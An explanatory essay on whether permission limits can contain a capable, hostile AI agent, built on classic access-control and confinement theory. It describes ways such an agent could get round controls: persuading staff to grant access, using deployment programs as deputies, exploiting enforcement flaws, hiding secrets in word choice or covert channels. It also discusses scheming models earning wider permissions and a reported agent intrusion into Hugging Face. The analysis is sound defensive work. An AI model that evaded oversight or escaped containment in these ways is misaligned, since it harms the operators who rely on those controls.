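# Can permission limits contain a capable, hostile AI model?

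## The argument that permissions limit harm whatever the model wants

An AI agent is an AI model that acts through tools such as a shell, a browser or a company's software. Least privilege is an old rule of computer security that gives a program or person only the access its task requires. Many security engineers now want to apply the rule to agents, which plan and carry out long chains of actions without a person approving each step. They expect it to limit the damage an agent can do. In its strong form, the claim is that this limit holds whatever the model's goals are, even if the model is hostile and very capable.

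Suppose a software company uses an agent to fix bugs. The agent can read the company's code repository and write files to a test server, where engineers try out changes before release. It has no production credential, which is a password or key for the machines that serve customers. If the model behind this agent were hostile, it could study the code for weaknesses, find a password left in a file by mistake, wipe the test server and delay the engineers by a week, or falsify test results so that a faulty change looks sound. With only the access it was given, it could not directly alter the production machines or read customers' records. The company can list these possible harms without knowing what the model wants. Engineers call the worst item on such a list the blast radius, meaning the most damage that can follow if one component turns hostile or fails.

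Even in this example, the agent can damage production without accessing it. An engineer who believes the false test results will use her own credential to install the faulty change on the production machines. Much of the dispute over permission limits concerns cases like this.

### Where the rule comes from

In 1975, Saltzer and Schroeder's *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* gave the rule its standard wording: every program and every user should work with the "least set of privileges necessary to complete the job". Their main reason was that the rule limits the damage from an accident or error. It also leaves fewer programs to audit when somebody suspects misuse. The argument about agents also needs two of the seven other design principles they listed: a system should refuse everything it doesn't explicitly allow, and it should check every access to every object.

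They also distinguished protection from the prevention of mistakes. A safeguard that a user can deliberately bypass may keep accidents rare, but it has little value against an attacker. Telling an agent in its prompt to leave the production servers alone only helps prevent mistakes, whereas withholding the credentials for those servers is a form of protection.

Hostile users had appeared in the literature three years earlier, in *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972), a panel's report to the US Air Force on how people with different security clearances could share one computer. Until then, the main defence had been to keep outsiders away from the machine. The panel assumed that the attacker had a legitimate account and could run any program he liked. A hostile AI agent is in a similar position, because it also has legitimate access to the system to do its work.

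The panel's answer was the reference monitor, which checks each attempt by a program to use other programs, data or devices against a list of what that program may do. The list can be a table with a row for each user or program, a column for each file or device, and the allowed uses in the cells. The bug-fixing agent's row would have "read" under the repository, "write" under the test server and a blank under production. Anderson required the monitor to be tamper-proof, to run on every request, and to be small enough for people to analyse and test completely, because otherwise they would have no grounds for believing that it meets the first two requirements.

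Anderson showed how demanding this is using a commercial system of the day, the Honeywell 635 and its operating system. The hardware kept each user's program inside its own area of memory, but the operating system suspended that check while it did work on the program's behalf, so the monitor did not always run. The whole operating system could not serve as the monitor either, because its 200,000 to 300,000 instructions were far too many to verify. Every known attempt by a team of hired attackers to break into systems of that generation had succeeded. Anderson added that if such a team failed, nobody would know whether the system was secure, a point that also bears on any test of an AI agent.

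In a modern deployment, the enforcement layer acts as the reference monitor. It consists of the software and hardware that allow or refuse each of the agent's requests, and it often includes a sandbox, an isolated computing environment meant to keep a program away from other systems.

### The argument stated exactly

Let $P$ be the set of actions that the enforcement layer will execute when the agent asks for them. It refuses all others. Let a policy $\pi$ be a complete rule for what the agent requests next, given everything it has seen so far. A helpful model, a confused one and a murderous one simply follow different policies. Let $R(P)$ be the set of outcomes that some sequence of actions from $P$ can bring about, and let $h(s)$ be the harm in outcome $s$. Then

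$$\text{harm}(\pi) \;\le\; \max_{s \in R(P)} h(s) \;=\; B(P) \qquad \text{for every policy } \pi.$$

Whatever the agent requests, the enforcement layer carries out only the requests that lie in $P$, so the result comes from some sequence of actions in $P$. That result therefore belongs to $R(P)$ and can be no worse than the worst member of $R(P)$. The harm of that worst member is $B(P)$, which expresses the blast radius as a number.

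Taking an action out of $P$ can remove sequences but cannot add any, so $B(P)$ either falls or stays the same. An operator should therefore give the agent the *least* privilege, meaning the smallest $P$ with which it can still do its job.

However, two sets of permissions that each have a small blast radius can have a very large one together. Microsoft's July 2026 guidance gives the example of an agent with access to email, files, a ticketing system and a code repository. Each connection looks low-risk when reviewed alone, but together they let the agent correlate data across systems and take actions that nobody authorised as a whole. The guidance also describes how $P$ grows in practice. A team gives an agent a broad read-only role because that is quick, later wants it to repair the problems it finds, grants wider permissions than the repair needs, and moves on. The value of $B(P)$ computed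 on the first day would then be wrong.

Because the bound holds for every policy, it does not depend on alignment, that is, on whether the model's goals match those of its operators. The proof also assumes nothing about the model's honesty, training or intelligence. But $B(P)$ is the true worst case, and in practice people have to estimate it. A model that is better than its operators at finding useful sequences of actions will find outcomes in $R(P)$ that they never considered. The bound still holds, but the operators' estimate of $B(P)$ may be far too low.

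Training a model to behave well changes the policy it follows, but the evidence of success comes largely from the model's conduct in tests, which a hostile model has every reason to pass. Monitoring leaves the policy unchanged and tries to catch harmful conduct in time. A person or another AI system must judge whether an action that could be innocent is part of something harmful, and will sometimes be wrong. A permission check requires no such judgement because it only tests whether the request is on a list. Microsoft warns operators against relying on prompts, or on the belief that "the agent will only do X", where they could have a hard boundary.

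A permission check is simple because it ignores purpose, but for the same reason it lets through every harmful use of a permitted action. Some jobs also need dangerous permissions. An agent that administers the production servers has to be able to change them, so its $B(P)$ stays large even after the operator removes every unneeded permission. For a job like that, the operator must trust the model, watch it, or keep the job for people, so the decision to deploy an agent often depends on its alignment even though the bound does not.

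### The premises, and where the objections land

Since the proof is valid, a critic has to deny something that it takes for granted, or deny that the resulting bound is any comfort. Five things have to be true:

1. The enforcement layer checks every action by which the agent can affect anything.
2. The checks are correct, so that the layer executes what is in $P$ and nothing else.
3. No person or program with permissions outside $P$ acts for the agent.
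4. The people who set $P$ do not widen it under the agent's influence.
5. The worst use of $P$ is tolerable.

Anderson's panel also assumed that the system identifies every user correctly, that the equipment and communication lines are physically secure, and that the hardware works. One can treat these assumptions as part of the first two.

The objection people raise most readily is that the agent could persuade someone to act for it or to widen $P$, which the argument assumes nobody does. The agent might convince an engineer to run a command on the production machines, or convince her manager that the agent needs its own production credential. The harm is still bounded. If $Q$ is the set of actions open to the person it persuades, the new bound is $B(P \cup Q)$. $Q$ adds little if that person is a junior tester and nearly everything if they are a chief administrator, so it matters a great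 deal whom the agent can talk to. Saltzer and Schroeder recommended mechanisms that need two separately held keys, so that no single deception or breach of trust is enough. Two-person approval applies the same idea by requiring two people to consent to an action. It helps less if both people rely on the same misleading report from the agent.

A second group of critics points to the channels the agent may use. Suppose the bug-fixing agent copies confidential code from the repository into an ordinary file on the test server, and an outsider can read that server. Every check has worked as designed, but the assumption that the worst use of $P$ is tolerable fails, because permissions that looked harmless were enough to give away a secret. Saltzer and Schroeder call the missing property "confinement", which means that a borrowed program can use the data but cannot release it. Operators try to restore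 some confinement with egress limits, which restrict where data may go or how much may leave. A subtler version of the objection concerns covert channels, which are paths that carry information although nobody built them for communication. If a program can signal by how busy it keeps a shared machine, it makes no request that an enforcement layer would recognise as sending a message, so the premise that every action is checked fails.

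The enforcement software may also have flaws. An agent that finds a zero-day, a flaw unknown to those who could fix it, may get the layer to execute actions outside $P$ or may bypass the layer altogether. Either way, the proof no longer applies to the actual system. What the agent gains depends on what the flawed component could do. GitLab's *A sandbox is only as closed as what an AI agent can* (2026), a post by researchers at the software company, draws this lesson from the July 2026 intrusion by OpenAI agents into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. It argues that an agent that takes over a destination on a sandbox's list of allowed contacts also gains access to everything that destination can reach. Operators usually consider only the data that could leave through each destination.

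These objections all raise the question of what to count in $R(P)$. It can be computed from the agent's permissions, which are the actions that the enforcement layer will carry out when the agent itself asks. This gives a small number, which is correct only if no other person or program extends the agent's reach. $R(P)$ can also be computed from the agent's authority, which is everything it can bring about, including through other programs and people, such as the engineer who installs the faulty change. The inequality is then true almost by definition, but the number may be enormous. It is easy to mistake the smaller number for a guaranteed limit on harm, which only the larger one provides.

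Saltzer and Schroeder warned that people who focus only on access controls, especially ones that no attacker could defeat even in principle, may trust the whole system more than they should.

### Compromised models and scheming models

The proof treats all hostile policies alike, but a model can come to follow such a policy in different ways, and the premises are more plausible for some of these than for others.

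A compromised model is one that an outsider steers, usually through prompt injection. A language model receives its operator's instructions and the material it is working on as one stream of text, and it does not reliably tell them apart. An attacker can hide instructions in a web page, email or document, and the agent may follow them when it reads the text. Krebs on Security (2026), a security news site, describes isolation as a core tenet of securing agents because operators need to control who and what can communicate with their agents.

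A scheming model pursues its own goals against its operators and hides this. It needs no hostile message to do so, so screening what the agent reads does not remove the cause. Every copy of the model may share the same goals, so the problem may not be limited to one copy, as it could be if the cause were a hostile document. A scheming model might also do excellent work for months while its operators, reasonably given their evidence, widen its permissions. This casts doubt on the premise that the people who set $P$ are free of the agent's influence, even if the agent never writes anything manipulative.

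Least privilege is fairly easy to apply against a compromised model. The operator can give the agent that reads strangers' email no access to anything valuable, and give the valuable access to an agent that reads only trusted material. The outside attacker also often knows little about the particular system. A scheming model may know the system well, perhaps because it helped write the software that confines it. So a test in which permission limits stop injected instructions is good evidence that they can contain compromised models, but rather weak evidence that they can contain scheming ones.

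Real cases may fit neither description. Eastland's *OpenAI's models secretly joined forces months ahead of hacking Hugging Face* reports OpenAI's account that its agents wanted to complete their assigned tasks, some of which were impossible without internet access. No outsider was steering them, and finishing an assignment is hardly a secret goal of their own, although they used methods their operators had tried to rule out. The permission argument has the advantage that nobody needs to decide which description fits. If its premises hold, the limit on harm applies to an overeager agent as well as a treacherous one.

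### Who holds the position

Least privilege for agents is close to official doctrine. In May 2026 Singapore hosted an international meeting on AI safety research. The consensus document that followed in July has more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, including AI developers, government institutes, universities and civil society. Least privilege is the first of ten principles for managing the risks of agents in a companion report. The contributors define it as limiting an agent's capabilities to the minimum necessary for its current task and context, and adjusting the limit as the task changes. They want any increase in access to require explicit authorisation, and they ask operators to run agents in isolated environments with restricted access to files and networks.

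They also describe the principle as one of the clearest areas of agreement between governments, though it is not yet an enforceable regulation. Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority tells developers to limit the tools available to each agent. China's Ministry of Industry and Information Technology recommends that agents never run with administrator privileges. AI companies have built similar limits into their products. OpenAI's Codex coding agents start with network access switched off and can edit files only in the folder they are working on. Anthropic says an operator must isolate both the file system and the network, because a compromised agent can use whichever one is left open to escape the limits on the other.

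None of this is an endorsement of the strong claim. The contributors in Singapore wrote that least privilege limits the *impact* of compromised or misbehaving agents, and they listed it with nine other principles, including human oversight and the ability to interrupt an agent. Their version also lets the limit change with the task, whereas the formal proof keeps $P$ fixed. Changing the limit is a real gain because the agent holds fewer permissions at any one moment, but somebody or something must keep deciding what the task now requires. Much of the information for that decision is likely to come from the agent. Changing limits therefore depend more on the premise that the agent does not influence those who set them.

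The boldest statement of this position came from OpenAI after a failure, the Hugging Face intrusion. Michael Dalton, a security engineer at the company, discussed the intrusion at the Black Hat security conference in August 2026. According to the trade publication Cybersecurity Dive, he urged defenders to put more effort into basic security measures, since agents are "bounded by the privileges they can obtain and the systems they can communicate with". A week later, GitLab quoted the remark as OpenAI's view and concluded that existing controls still work if people draw up their lists of allowed contacts much more carefully.

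Dalton's claim that an agent cannot exceed the privileges it can *obtain* is weaker than it sounds, because it is true of any agent in any system, including one with no effective limits. The formal argument concerns the privileges that somebody *gave* the agent, and it is useful only to the extent that these match the privileges the agent can obtain. Saltzer and Schroeder described the same gap in 1975 with an imaginary user named O'Hara. To find out whether O'Hara could ever access a certain file, they pointed out, one must check whether he has access today, whether he can change the rule about who has access, whether he can change the rule about who may change that rule, and so on.

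## What theory proves about gaining access that was never granted

*Protection in Operating Systems* (Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman, 1976) proved that no general method can take a system's current permissions and its rules for changing them, and determine whether someone could ever acquire a right they lack today. For narrower families of systems, a computer can answer this question quickly and count how many people would have to help. If the one seeking access is an AI agent, that count is the number of people it would have to persuade.

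### The access matrix and the safety question

A reference monitor consults a table called an access matrix. Its rows list users and programs, called subjects, and its columns list files and devices, called objects. Subjects also count as objects, since one program can hold rights over another. A cell may contain the right "own" as well as "read" or "write".

Harrison and colleagues combined the matrix with a set of commands that change it. A command first checks that certain rights are in certain cells, then carries out a list of steps. There are only six kinds of step: enter a right, delete a right, create a subject, destroy a subject, create an object, and destroy an object. For example, a command could let a file's owner share it with a friend by checking for "own" in the owner's cell and, if it is there, entering "read" in the friend's cell.

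A system leaks a right if some sequence of commands adds that right to a cell that didn't contain it. If no sequence does, the system is safe for that right. A right counts as leaked even if the same command deletes it again, because a program can read the file before the deletion. By this definition, giving an agent new access for only five minutes is still a leak.

By the literal definition of a leak, nearly every useful system leaks, since owners share files on purpose. Harrison and colleagues therefore proposed deleting the owner from the matrix, along with any other "reliable" subjects who could pass the right on but whom the owner trusts not to, and then asking what everyone else could do. With an AI agent, much depends on which staff the operator deletes, because leaving people in the matrix amounts to assuming that the agent can persuade all of them, and none of those deleted.

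### Why no algorithm answers it for every system

The proof makes a permission system work as a Turing machine, an idealised computer with a finite number of internal states and an endless tape of cells, each holding one symbol. The machine reads one cell at a time. Its current state and the symbol it reads determine what it writes there, which state it enters next, and whether it moves left or right. Mathematicians have known since the 1930s that no algorithm can tell, for every such machine, whether it will ever reach a given final state.

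Harrison and colleagues represent each tape cell that the Turing machine has visited as a subject, and each subject owns the next so that the cells stay in order. Each subject holds a right over itself that represents the symbol in its cell. The subject for the cell being read also holds a right over itself that represents the machine's state. Each possible move of the machine becomes a command that checks for the old state and symbol and replaces them with the new ones. If the machine moves onto fresh tape, a command creates another subject.

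At most one command can run at any moment, so the permission system simulates the Turing machine step by step. The right that represents the final state appears in the matrix if and only if the machine reaches that state. An algorithm that decided safety for every permission system would therefore also decide whether any given Turing machine reaches its final state, which is impossible. The same construction yields a single permission system whose safety no algorithm can decide for every starting matrix.

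None of this prevents engineers from proving that a particular system is safe. According to Miller and Shapiro's *Paradigm Regained* (2003), the theorem shows that it is "depressingly easy" to design rules that make safety undecidable, but people often take it to mean that safety can never be decided. Tripunitara and Li, in *The Foundational work of Harrison-Ruzzo-Ullman Revisited*, found and repaired two mistakes in the 1976 paper. The main theorem still holds, and they also proved it for the version of the question that matters most here, which is whether a particular subject can get a particular right to a particular object.

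The theorem does not apply to some restricted systems. If every command consists of a single step, an algorithm can decide the question, but few real systems qualify because even "create a file and own it" takes two steps. If no command can create anything, the matrix stays finite and a computer can in principle try every possibility. Harrison and colleagues showed that this case is complete for polynomial space, so the work probably grows exponentially with the size of the matrix. Real computers are also finite, so the question is decidable for all of them in this rather unhelpful sense. Banning the deletion of rights, subjects and objects still leaves the question undecidable, according to Purdue University's lecture notes *The Harrison-Ruzzo-Ullman Model*.

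### Four fixed rules and a fast test

The general problem is so hard because designers may write any commands they like. Jones, Lipton and Snyder (1976) instead studied one fixed set of rules in *A Linear time algorithm for deciding security*. They were reacting to stories of supposedly secure systems that attackers had broken within hours, and suspected that simple protection rules interacted in ways that informal arguments did not cover.

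Their take-grant model is a diagram with a point for each subject and object. An arrow from one point to another carries the rights that the first holds over the second. Two of these rights, "take" and "grant", control how all the others move. In the version that Snyder (1980), in *Theft and Conspiracy in the Take-Grant Protection Model*, analysed, a subject can do four things:

- **Take:** if it has "take" over someone, it can acquire any right that this someone holds.
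- **Grant:** if it has "grant" over someone, it can give them any right that it holds itself.
- **Create:** it can make a new subject or object and hold any rights over it.
- **Remove:** it can give up rights that it holds.

In a company, an administrator who can log in as another employee has something like the "take" right over her, and a manager who can add people to access lists has something like the "grant" right over them.

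If the diagram contains only subjects, one subject can acquire a right exactly when a chain of "take" or "grant" arrows connects it to another that has the right. The arrows may point in either direction. For example, suppose a manager has "take" over a clerk, which lets her take the clerk's rights. The clerk can also get one of her rights if she cooperates. The clerk creates a folder and holds both "take" and "grant" over it. The manager takes the "grant" right over the folder from the clerk and uses it to put one of her own rights in the folder. The clerk then takes that right out.

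Files and other passive objects can't apply rules, so chains that run through them carry rights only if the arrows follow certain patterns. The full test also checks these patterns. Its running time grows in proportion to the number of points and arrows, so even a company with many thousands of accounts could run it. The doctoral thesis *Practical Take-Grant Systems* applied an extended version of the model to an existing computer system and concluded that the model can expose security flaws.

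### Theft, and how many people must help

The sharing test assumes that everybody cooperates. Snyder studied what happens when they don't, starting with theft, where somebody acquires a right without any of its original holders granting it. He proved that a subject that lacks a right can steal it if and only if it can obtain "take" over somebody who has it. Under his definition, the holders can't grant the stolen right itself, but a thief may still trick one of them into granting another right that leads to it.

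Snyder then counted the conspirators, meaning the subjects that have to apply at least one rule. For each subject, he worked out where it can leave rights and where it can pick them up. He linked two subjects if one can pass a right to the other, either directly or by leaving it somewhere the other can reach. He proved that the smallest possible conspiracy consists of the subjects on the shortest path through these links from a subject that can deliver the right to the recipient to one that can get it from a holder. The first may be the recipient itself, and the second may be the holder.

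Suppose an agent has no right to a customer database. In the simplest design, the database owner can read it and has "grant" over the agent, so one command from her gives the agent access. In a more careful design, she has "grant" only over a team lead, who has "grant" over the agent. She can't give the agent anything directly, and the team lead has no database access to give, so the agent gets access only if both of them act.

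The careful design can lose its advantage in at least two ways. The company may employ an administrator who can log in as the database owner and edit the agent's permissions. He can take the owner's access right and grant it to the agent without the owner doing anything, which is theft in Snyder's sense. Or the team lead may ask for database access for some ordinary reason. Once she has it, she can pass it to the agent without anyone else's help.

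| Design | Who must act | People needed | Must the database owner act? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owner can grant to the agent | Owner | 1 | Yes |
| Owner can grant only to the team lead, who can grant to the agent | Owner and team lead | 2 | Yes |
| The same, plus an administrator who can log in as the owner and grant to the agent | Administrator | 1 | No |
| The two-step design after the team lead has received access | Team lead | 1 | No |

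In each of these cases, the agent only has to get other people to apply their rules, perhaps with a plausible request or a misleading report, and applies none itself. Anyone it persuades counts as a conspirator in this model, whether that person is corrupt, mistaken or just working through a queue of tickets. The calculation shows which people the agent must persuade. It doesn't cover how easily an AI can persuade them, which is an empirical question.

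The last row of the table is the most worrying in practice. Any ordinary grant can shorten the path, so a company that computed a count of two in January may have a count of one by March even if nobody made a mistake. Checking afterwards is harder because, as Snyder noted, conspirators can hide what they did by removing the rights they used.

A count of two is also weaker than two-person approval. Each take-grant rule has a single initiator, so the take-grant model can't represent an action that needs two consents at once. The commands of Harrison and colleagues can, because they may check several rights before they run. In the two-step design, the owner may believe she is only helping the team lead, while the team lead believes the owner has approved the agent's access. One convincing story may therefore be enough for the agent to get both people to act.

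### Permission and authority

So far the agent has been trying to obtain the *right* to read the database, but it may only want the contents. *The Transfer of Information and Authority in a Protection System* (Bishop and Snyder, 1979) distinguishes these two goals. In a *de jure* transfer, a user acquires the authority to read the information. In a *de facto* transfer, the user gets the information itself, usually as a copy and with other people's help, but may never be able to acquire the authority to read the original.

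In the two-step design, the owner could paste the customer list into a message to the agent. The agent needs two people to get the access right but only one to get the data, so an operator who counts only the people needed for the right would be too confident. Bishop (1996), in *Conspiracy and Information Flow in the Take-Grant Protection Model*, worked out how many actors are necessary and sufficient to share information. He used the result to narrow down who could have taken part in a theft on a network.

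Mark Miller, a computer scientist who works on programming languages and security, built on this work and drew a wider distinction between a program's permissions and its authority, which includes what it can bring about through others. His thesis, *Robust Composition* (2006), gives the example of a Unix password file that Alice may change and Bob may not. If Alice writes whatever Bob asks her to, Bob has the authority to change the file without having the permission.

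Bob's authority therefore depends on how Alice behaves. If she let him correct only his own entry, he would have much less authority, although the access matrix would be the same. Miller and Shapiro point out that calculations based on permissions alone treat every program as hostile. Such a calculation can reliably rule out a program gaining access, but otherwise shows only that it might. They thought this had led researchers to declare some policies impossible, such as withdrawing a right after giving it, when programmers were already enforcing them with small programs that controlled access for others. Analysts who take the behaviour of those programs into account get a tighter but still valid bound on authority.

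Engineers could use both approaches for AI agents. They can predict the behaviour of a short gatekeeping program if they can analyse all of its code. Nobody can yet do this for a large language model, let alone an employee, so it is safer to assume that they will use whatever rights they have. Miller's definitions were informal. *Permission and Authority Revisited* (Drossopoulou, Noble and colleagues, 2016) later proposed formal definitions, which separate what a program can do now from what it may eventually be able to do, and bounds based on behaviour from bounds based only on what is connected to what.

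Miller and Shapiro found it unclear whether Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of least privilege should mean least permission or least authority, and thought the difference enormous. They compared two ways of copying a file in Unix. A user can give the copying program two file names, but then the program needs all of the user's access to files, because the user might name any of them. Or the user's command shell can open the two files and hand them to the program, which then needs no other file access. An operator could likewise give an agent a whole account and tell it which files to use, or give it only those files.

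### The confused deputy

A program can act for an attacker without anybody deciding to help. Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988) tells a "nearly true" story from Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Users could run a compiler, a program that translates code, and name a file for its debugging output. The compiler also recorded statistics about its own use, so the engineers had given it permission to write files in its home directory, where the company also kept its billing records. One user learned the name of the billing file and gave it as the destination for his debugging output. The operating system allowed the compiler to overwrite the file because it had permission to write in that directory, and the billing information was lost.

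The user had no permission to overwrite that file, and the compiler was doing its intended job. Hardy traced the failure to the compiler's two sources of authority. It used the company's authority for the statistics and the user's for the debugging output, but it could not specify which one to use for a given file. The engineers first added a command for switching between the two, but some applications soon needed more than two.

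His preferred solution was the capability, a reference that both identifies an object and carries the right to use it. The company would give the compiler a capability for the statistics file, and the user would supply one for the output file. A user without the right to use the billing file would have no capability to supply for it, so knowing the file's name would not help.

An AI agent can be a deputy itself, but a hostile agent might also find one to use. Suppose the bug-fixing agent can write to a folder on the test server, and a deployment program with the production credential installs whatever it finds there. The agent can then change production without holding the credential or persuading anyone. Snyder's count treats the deployment program as one conspirator, just like an employee, but an employee may refuse, whereas the program installs the files every time. An operator counting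 the people whose cooperation the agent needs to reach production should therefore treat such programs as part of the agent.

An agent can also be the confused deputy, as when a prompt injection succeeds. Capabilities help because they reduce the access the agent could misuse. They would not fully prevent the confusion, because a language model chooses which capability to use for which output after reading text that an attacker may have written, whereas the compiler's code determines that choice.

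### Permissions that combine across agents

Microsoft warned that when a single agent has several connections, permissions that look harmless can be harmful in combination. The same can happen when the permissions belong to different agents. *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI* (Parisel, 2026) proposes a way to find such combinations before a company deploys the agents.

He draws an arrow from one agent to another if two conditions hold. First, the agents must meet: either one can write to something that the other reads, or they can message each other directly. Messages count in both directions, because an agent that delegates a task also reads the reply, which may contain hidden instructions. Second, their permissions must reach across a large enough part of the company. Parisel arranges the company's resources in a tree and gives two different resources the distance

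$$2^{-(2D+1)},$$

where $D$ is the depth of the smallest unit that contains both. Two resources that have only the whole company in common are 1/2 apart, and each further level they share divides the distance by four. A multiplier between 1 and 2 reflects how sensitive they are. He calls the result a "compositional blast radius", though it measures how far apart two resources are and says nothing directly about how much harm would follow. The company chooses the threshold at which a distance is large enough for an arrow.

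An agent's "effective autonomy" then consists of its own permitted actions and those of every agent it can reach by following arrows. Parisel tests for collusion by looking for three patterns. In the first, one agent can both approve another agent's access and influence that agent's behavior. In the second, an agent that wants access can influence the agent that approves it. In the third, a line of influence connects parts of the company that company policy keeps separate.

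In his worked example, one of ten agents is trying to get a release that it can't approve itself, but it can write to the evidence queue that the approving agent reads. It also writes a market-risk report in the finance department, while the approving agent reads a deployment policy in engineering. The distance between the report and the policy is 1/8, which the multiplier of 1.75 raises to about 0.219. That exactly meets the example's threshold, so there is an arrow and the test flags the pair. Someone who reviewed the two agents separately could easily miss the problem, since neither can both request and approve the release.

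With $n$ agents that have at most $m$ permitted actions each, the calculation compares at most $n(n-1)m^2$ pairs of actions. For 100 agents with 50 actions each, that is about 25 million comparisons, which an ordinary computer can do easily.

However, the method can miss channels that a hostile agent could use. In the same example, the approving agent writes its decisions to a queue that the requesting agent reads, but the graph omits this channel because its distance, about 0.014, is below the threshold. A company that wanted a true upper limit on what hostile agents could do would have to set the threshold to zero, and might then find that nearly all its agents are connected. In other respects the method overstates the risk, because it assumes that an agent gains every power of any agent it can influence. Parisel presents the graph as a screening tool and doesn't claim that every path would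 work. He tested it only on an invented company. The graph also leaves out employees, although an operator could add them as further points.

### What an operator can compute

These results offer a middle course between the two numbers from the formal argument, the small one based on permissions and the possibly enormous one based on authority. Let $B_k$ be the worst harm that the agent can cause if at most $k$ people act for it. Then

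$$B_0 \le B_1 \le B_2 \le \dots$$

$B_0$ is the blast radius when nobody helps, including anything the agent can obtain through programs that act on its requests. As the number of recruits $k$ grows, $B_k$ approaches the full authority bound. In the two-step design, the agent needs two recruits to read the database through its own access ($B_2$), but only one to get a copy of the contents ($B_1$). A company of 1,000 people has 499,500 possible pairs of recruits, few enough for a computer to try them all. An operator could then require, for instance, that no two people be enough to give the agent control of the production machines.

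The calculation holds for any strategy a hostile model might use, even if the model is scheming and far more capable than its operators, but only if the enforcement software applies the rules correctly. A flaw in that software can give the model access that the calculation leaves out.

The permission model also has to include everyone who can act for anyone else. A company can export most of its formal permissions from its own systems, but the export won't include the password that two colleagues share, the supplier with an old remote login, or the manager whose requests nobody questions. An extra arrow in the model makes the operator too cautious, but a missing one is worse because it can lead the operator to rule out access that may be possible. For most companies, finding every informal arrangement among their staff is probably a bigger obstacle than the undecidability theorem, since they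 can choose rules simple enough to analyse.

Even with a complete list of people and programs, these models would not cover influence through channels that the system's rules don't recognise. Miller and Shapiro explicitly exclude covert channels from their analysis.

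## What theory says about information leaving through permitted channels

An agent that is allowed to read a secret and send messages needs no further access to leak it. In *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, Lampson (1973) asked whether someone could run an untrusted program on confidential data and be certain that none of it would leak. He argued that this was possible in principle, but might be so burdensome that people would rather accept a small leak.

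### The confinement problem

Lampson imagined a customer running someone else's program. For example, a company might run a supplier's payroll program on its staff records. The company can give the program only the records it needs, but the program may still do the work badly or pass those records to the supplier. If the work is bad, the company can use the wrong results to claim its money back, but a leak usually leaves no sign.

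The operator of an AI agent is in the customer's position. A leak might go to an outsider who has planted instructions in a document or, if the model is scheming, to another copy of the same model.

Lampson sorted the ways a program can leak data into three kinds. A storage channel is a place the program can write to and somebody else can read, such as a temporary file. A legitimate channel is an output the program is supposed to produce. His example was the bill, which the supplier has to see, so a program could encode data in the amount. The rest are covert channels, such as the load the program puts on a shared machine. Other activity on the machine makes this signal noisy, but a suitable code can still get data through reliably. Reducing the program's effect on the load only slows the leak, unless the effect reaches zero.

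Lampson then looked for rules that would confine any program. The program must keep nothing between runs, because otherwise it could store a customer's data for its owner to collect on a later run. If it also calls no other program, nothing can leak. Lampson thought this total isolation "quite impractical", since even an innocent-looking request to the operating system can carry information. He therefore allowed a confined program to call others if each was either confined too or trusted not to leak.

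Agents that keep notes between tasks break the rule against memory. Cloudflare's *Sandbox security* tells customers who run untrusted code on its machines that a separate sandbox for each user or job keeps one user's files away from another's code. It also warns that restoring a saved sandbox brings back everything in it, including any password. The rule about calling other programs is harder to follow. An agent that uses a search engine, a ticketing system and a code-hosting site calls three programs that its operator probably can't confine, so the operator has to trust them.

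For legitimate and covert channels, Lampson proposed "masking", in which the customer decides what goes into the channel. A customer could work out the bill in advance from the supplier's published prices, and the supplier could refuse the job if it disagreed. To mask the load on a shared machine, the operating system would have to hold the program to a pattern fixed beforehand, perhaps by slowing it down. A less demanding option was to let some data leak but limit the rate. Both approaches require finding the channels first, and Lampson doubted that anyone could rigorously identify all of them in even a moderately complex system.

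### Why useful output gives something away

*Security Policies and Security Models* (Goguen and Meseguer, 1982) defines security without listing channels. One group of users is *noninterfering* with another if nothing the first group does changes what the second group sees. More precisely, if the first group's commands are removed from any sequence the users might enter, the second group must still see exactly the same thing. This definition covers every channel, provided that what the second group sees includes the timing of outputs as well as their content.

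For an agent, let $s$ be a secret that it has read, let $x$ be a request from an outsider, and let $f(s,x)$ be everything that the outsider can observe in response. Keeping the secret perfectly then requires

$$f(s,x) = f(s',x) \qquad \text{for all } s,\ s' \text{ and } x.$$

The outsider must observe the same thing whatever the secret is. If the agent makes some choices at random, as language models usually do, the probabilities of those choices must not depend on the secret either.

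Suppose a company tells an agent the lowest price it will accept for a machine and lets the agent negotiate with a buyer. The buyer offers $90. A useful agent accepts if the lowest price is $80 and refuses if it is $100. Its answer depends on the secret, so the agent violates noninterference, and the buyer learns something about the lowest price. To comply, the agent would have to ignore the lowest price when it answers, which would make it useless as a negotiator. The same is true of any agent whose output to an outsider is useful only because it depends on the secret.

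The restriction applies only to people who aren't allowed to know the secret. The agent can discuss the lowest price with the sales manager who set it. For many jobs, such as analysing confidential records for the department that owns them, the operator can aim for noninterference by sending all the output to people who are already allowed to see the records. This won't work if the agent has to negotiate, answer customers' questions from private files, or publish code that it developed in a confidential repository.

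An operator who can't prevent all leakage can still limit it. If an outsider can distinguish $N$ possible responses, one response carries at most $\log_2 N$ bits of information. For example, when an agent accepts or refuses a buyer's offer, its answer carries at most one bit. Answers to twenty offers carry up to 20 bits, enough to identify one price among about a million. An honest agent could leak this much to a buyer who keeps making offers. A hostile agent could use the same 20 answers to send part of a password, although it would then negotiate badly.

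Written output gives a hostile agent much more room to leak information. If a report has 256 places where either of two wordings would work equally well, the agent's choices can encode a 256-bit encryption key. The report can still be accurate and well written, so a reviewer who checks only whether it is correct would have no reason to object.

Masking would mean a person or a trusted program makes those choices instead of the agent. Software that tracks where data came from can enforce a coarser rule, such as keeping anything derived from the payroll out of emails to outsiders. Somebody still has to decide which exceptions to allow when the job requires them.

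### How much leakage is tolerable

The US Department of Defense (1985) quantified tolerable leakage in its *Trusted Computer System Evaluation Criteria*, which it used to judge computers that would handle classified information. Its definition of covert channels was broader than Lampson's and included storage that one program could use to pass information to another against the rules. It considered a covert channel's capacity "high" if it exceeded 100 bits a second, because many computer terminals of the time ran at about that speed. It considered channels below one bit a second acceptable in most settings. It also wanted systems to be able, where possible, to record the use of any channel that might exceed one bit in ten seconds.

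These figures were a compromise. *A Guideline on Covert Channels*, the chapter that contains them, explains that reducing a channel's rate often slows the computer for legitimate users, and that many slow channels are deeply ingrained in a system's design. According to *Architectural Implications of Covert Channels*, a covert channel is typically a side effect of trusted software working properly. Engineers could therefore remove every bug from an enforcement layer and still leave such channels open. The same work points out that a malicious user with a high clearance doesn't need covert channels to leak secret data. An agent that can email outsiders doesn't need them either, so closing covert channels is worthwhile only after the operator has dealt with the ordinary ones.

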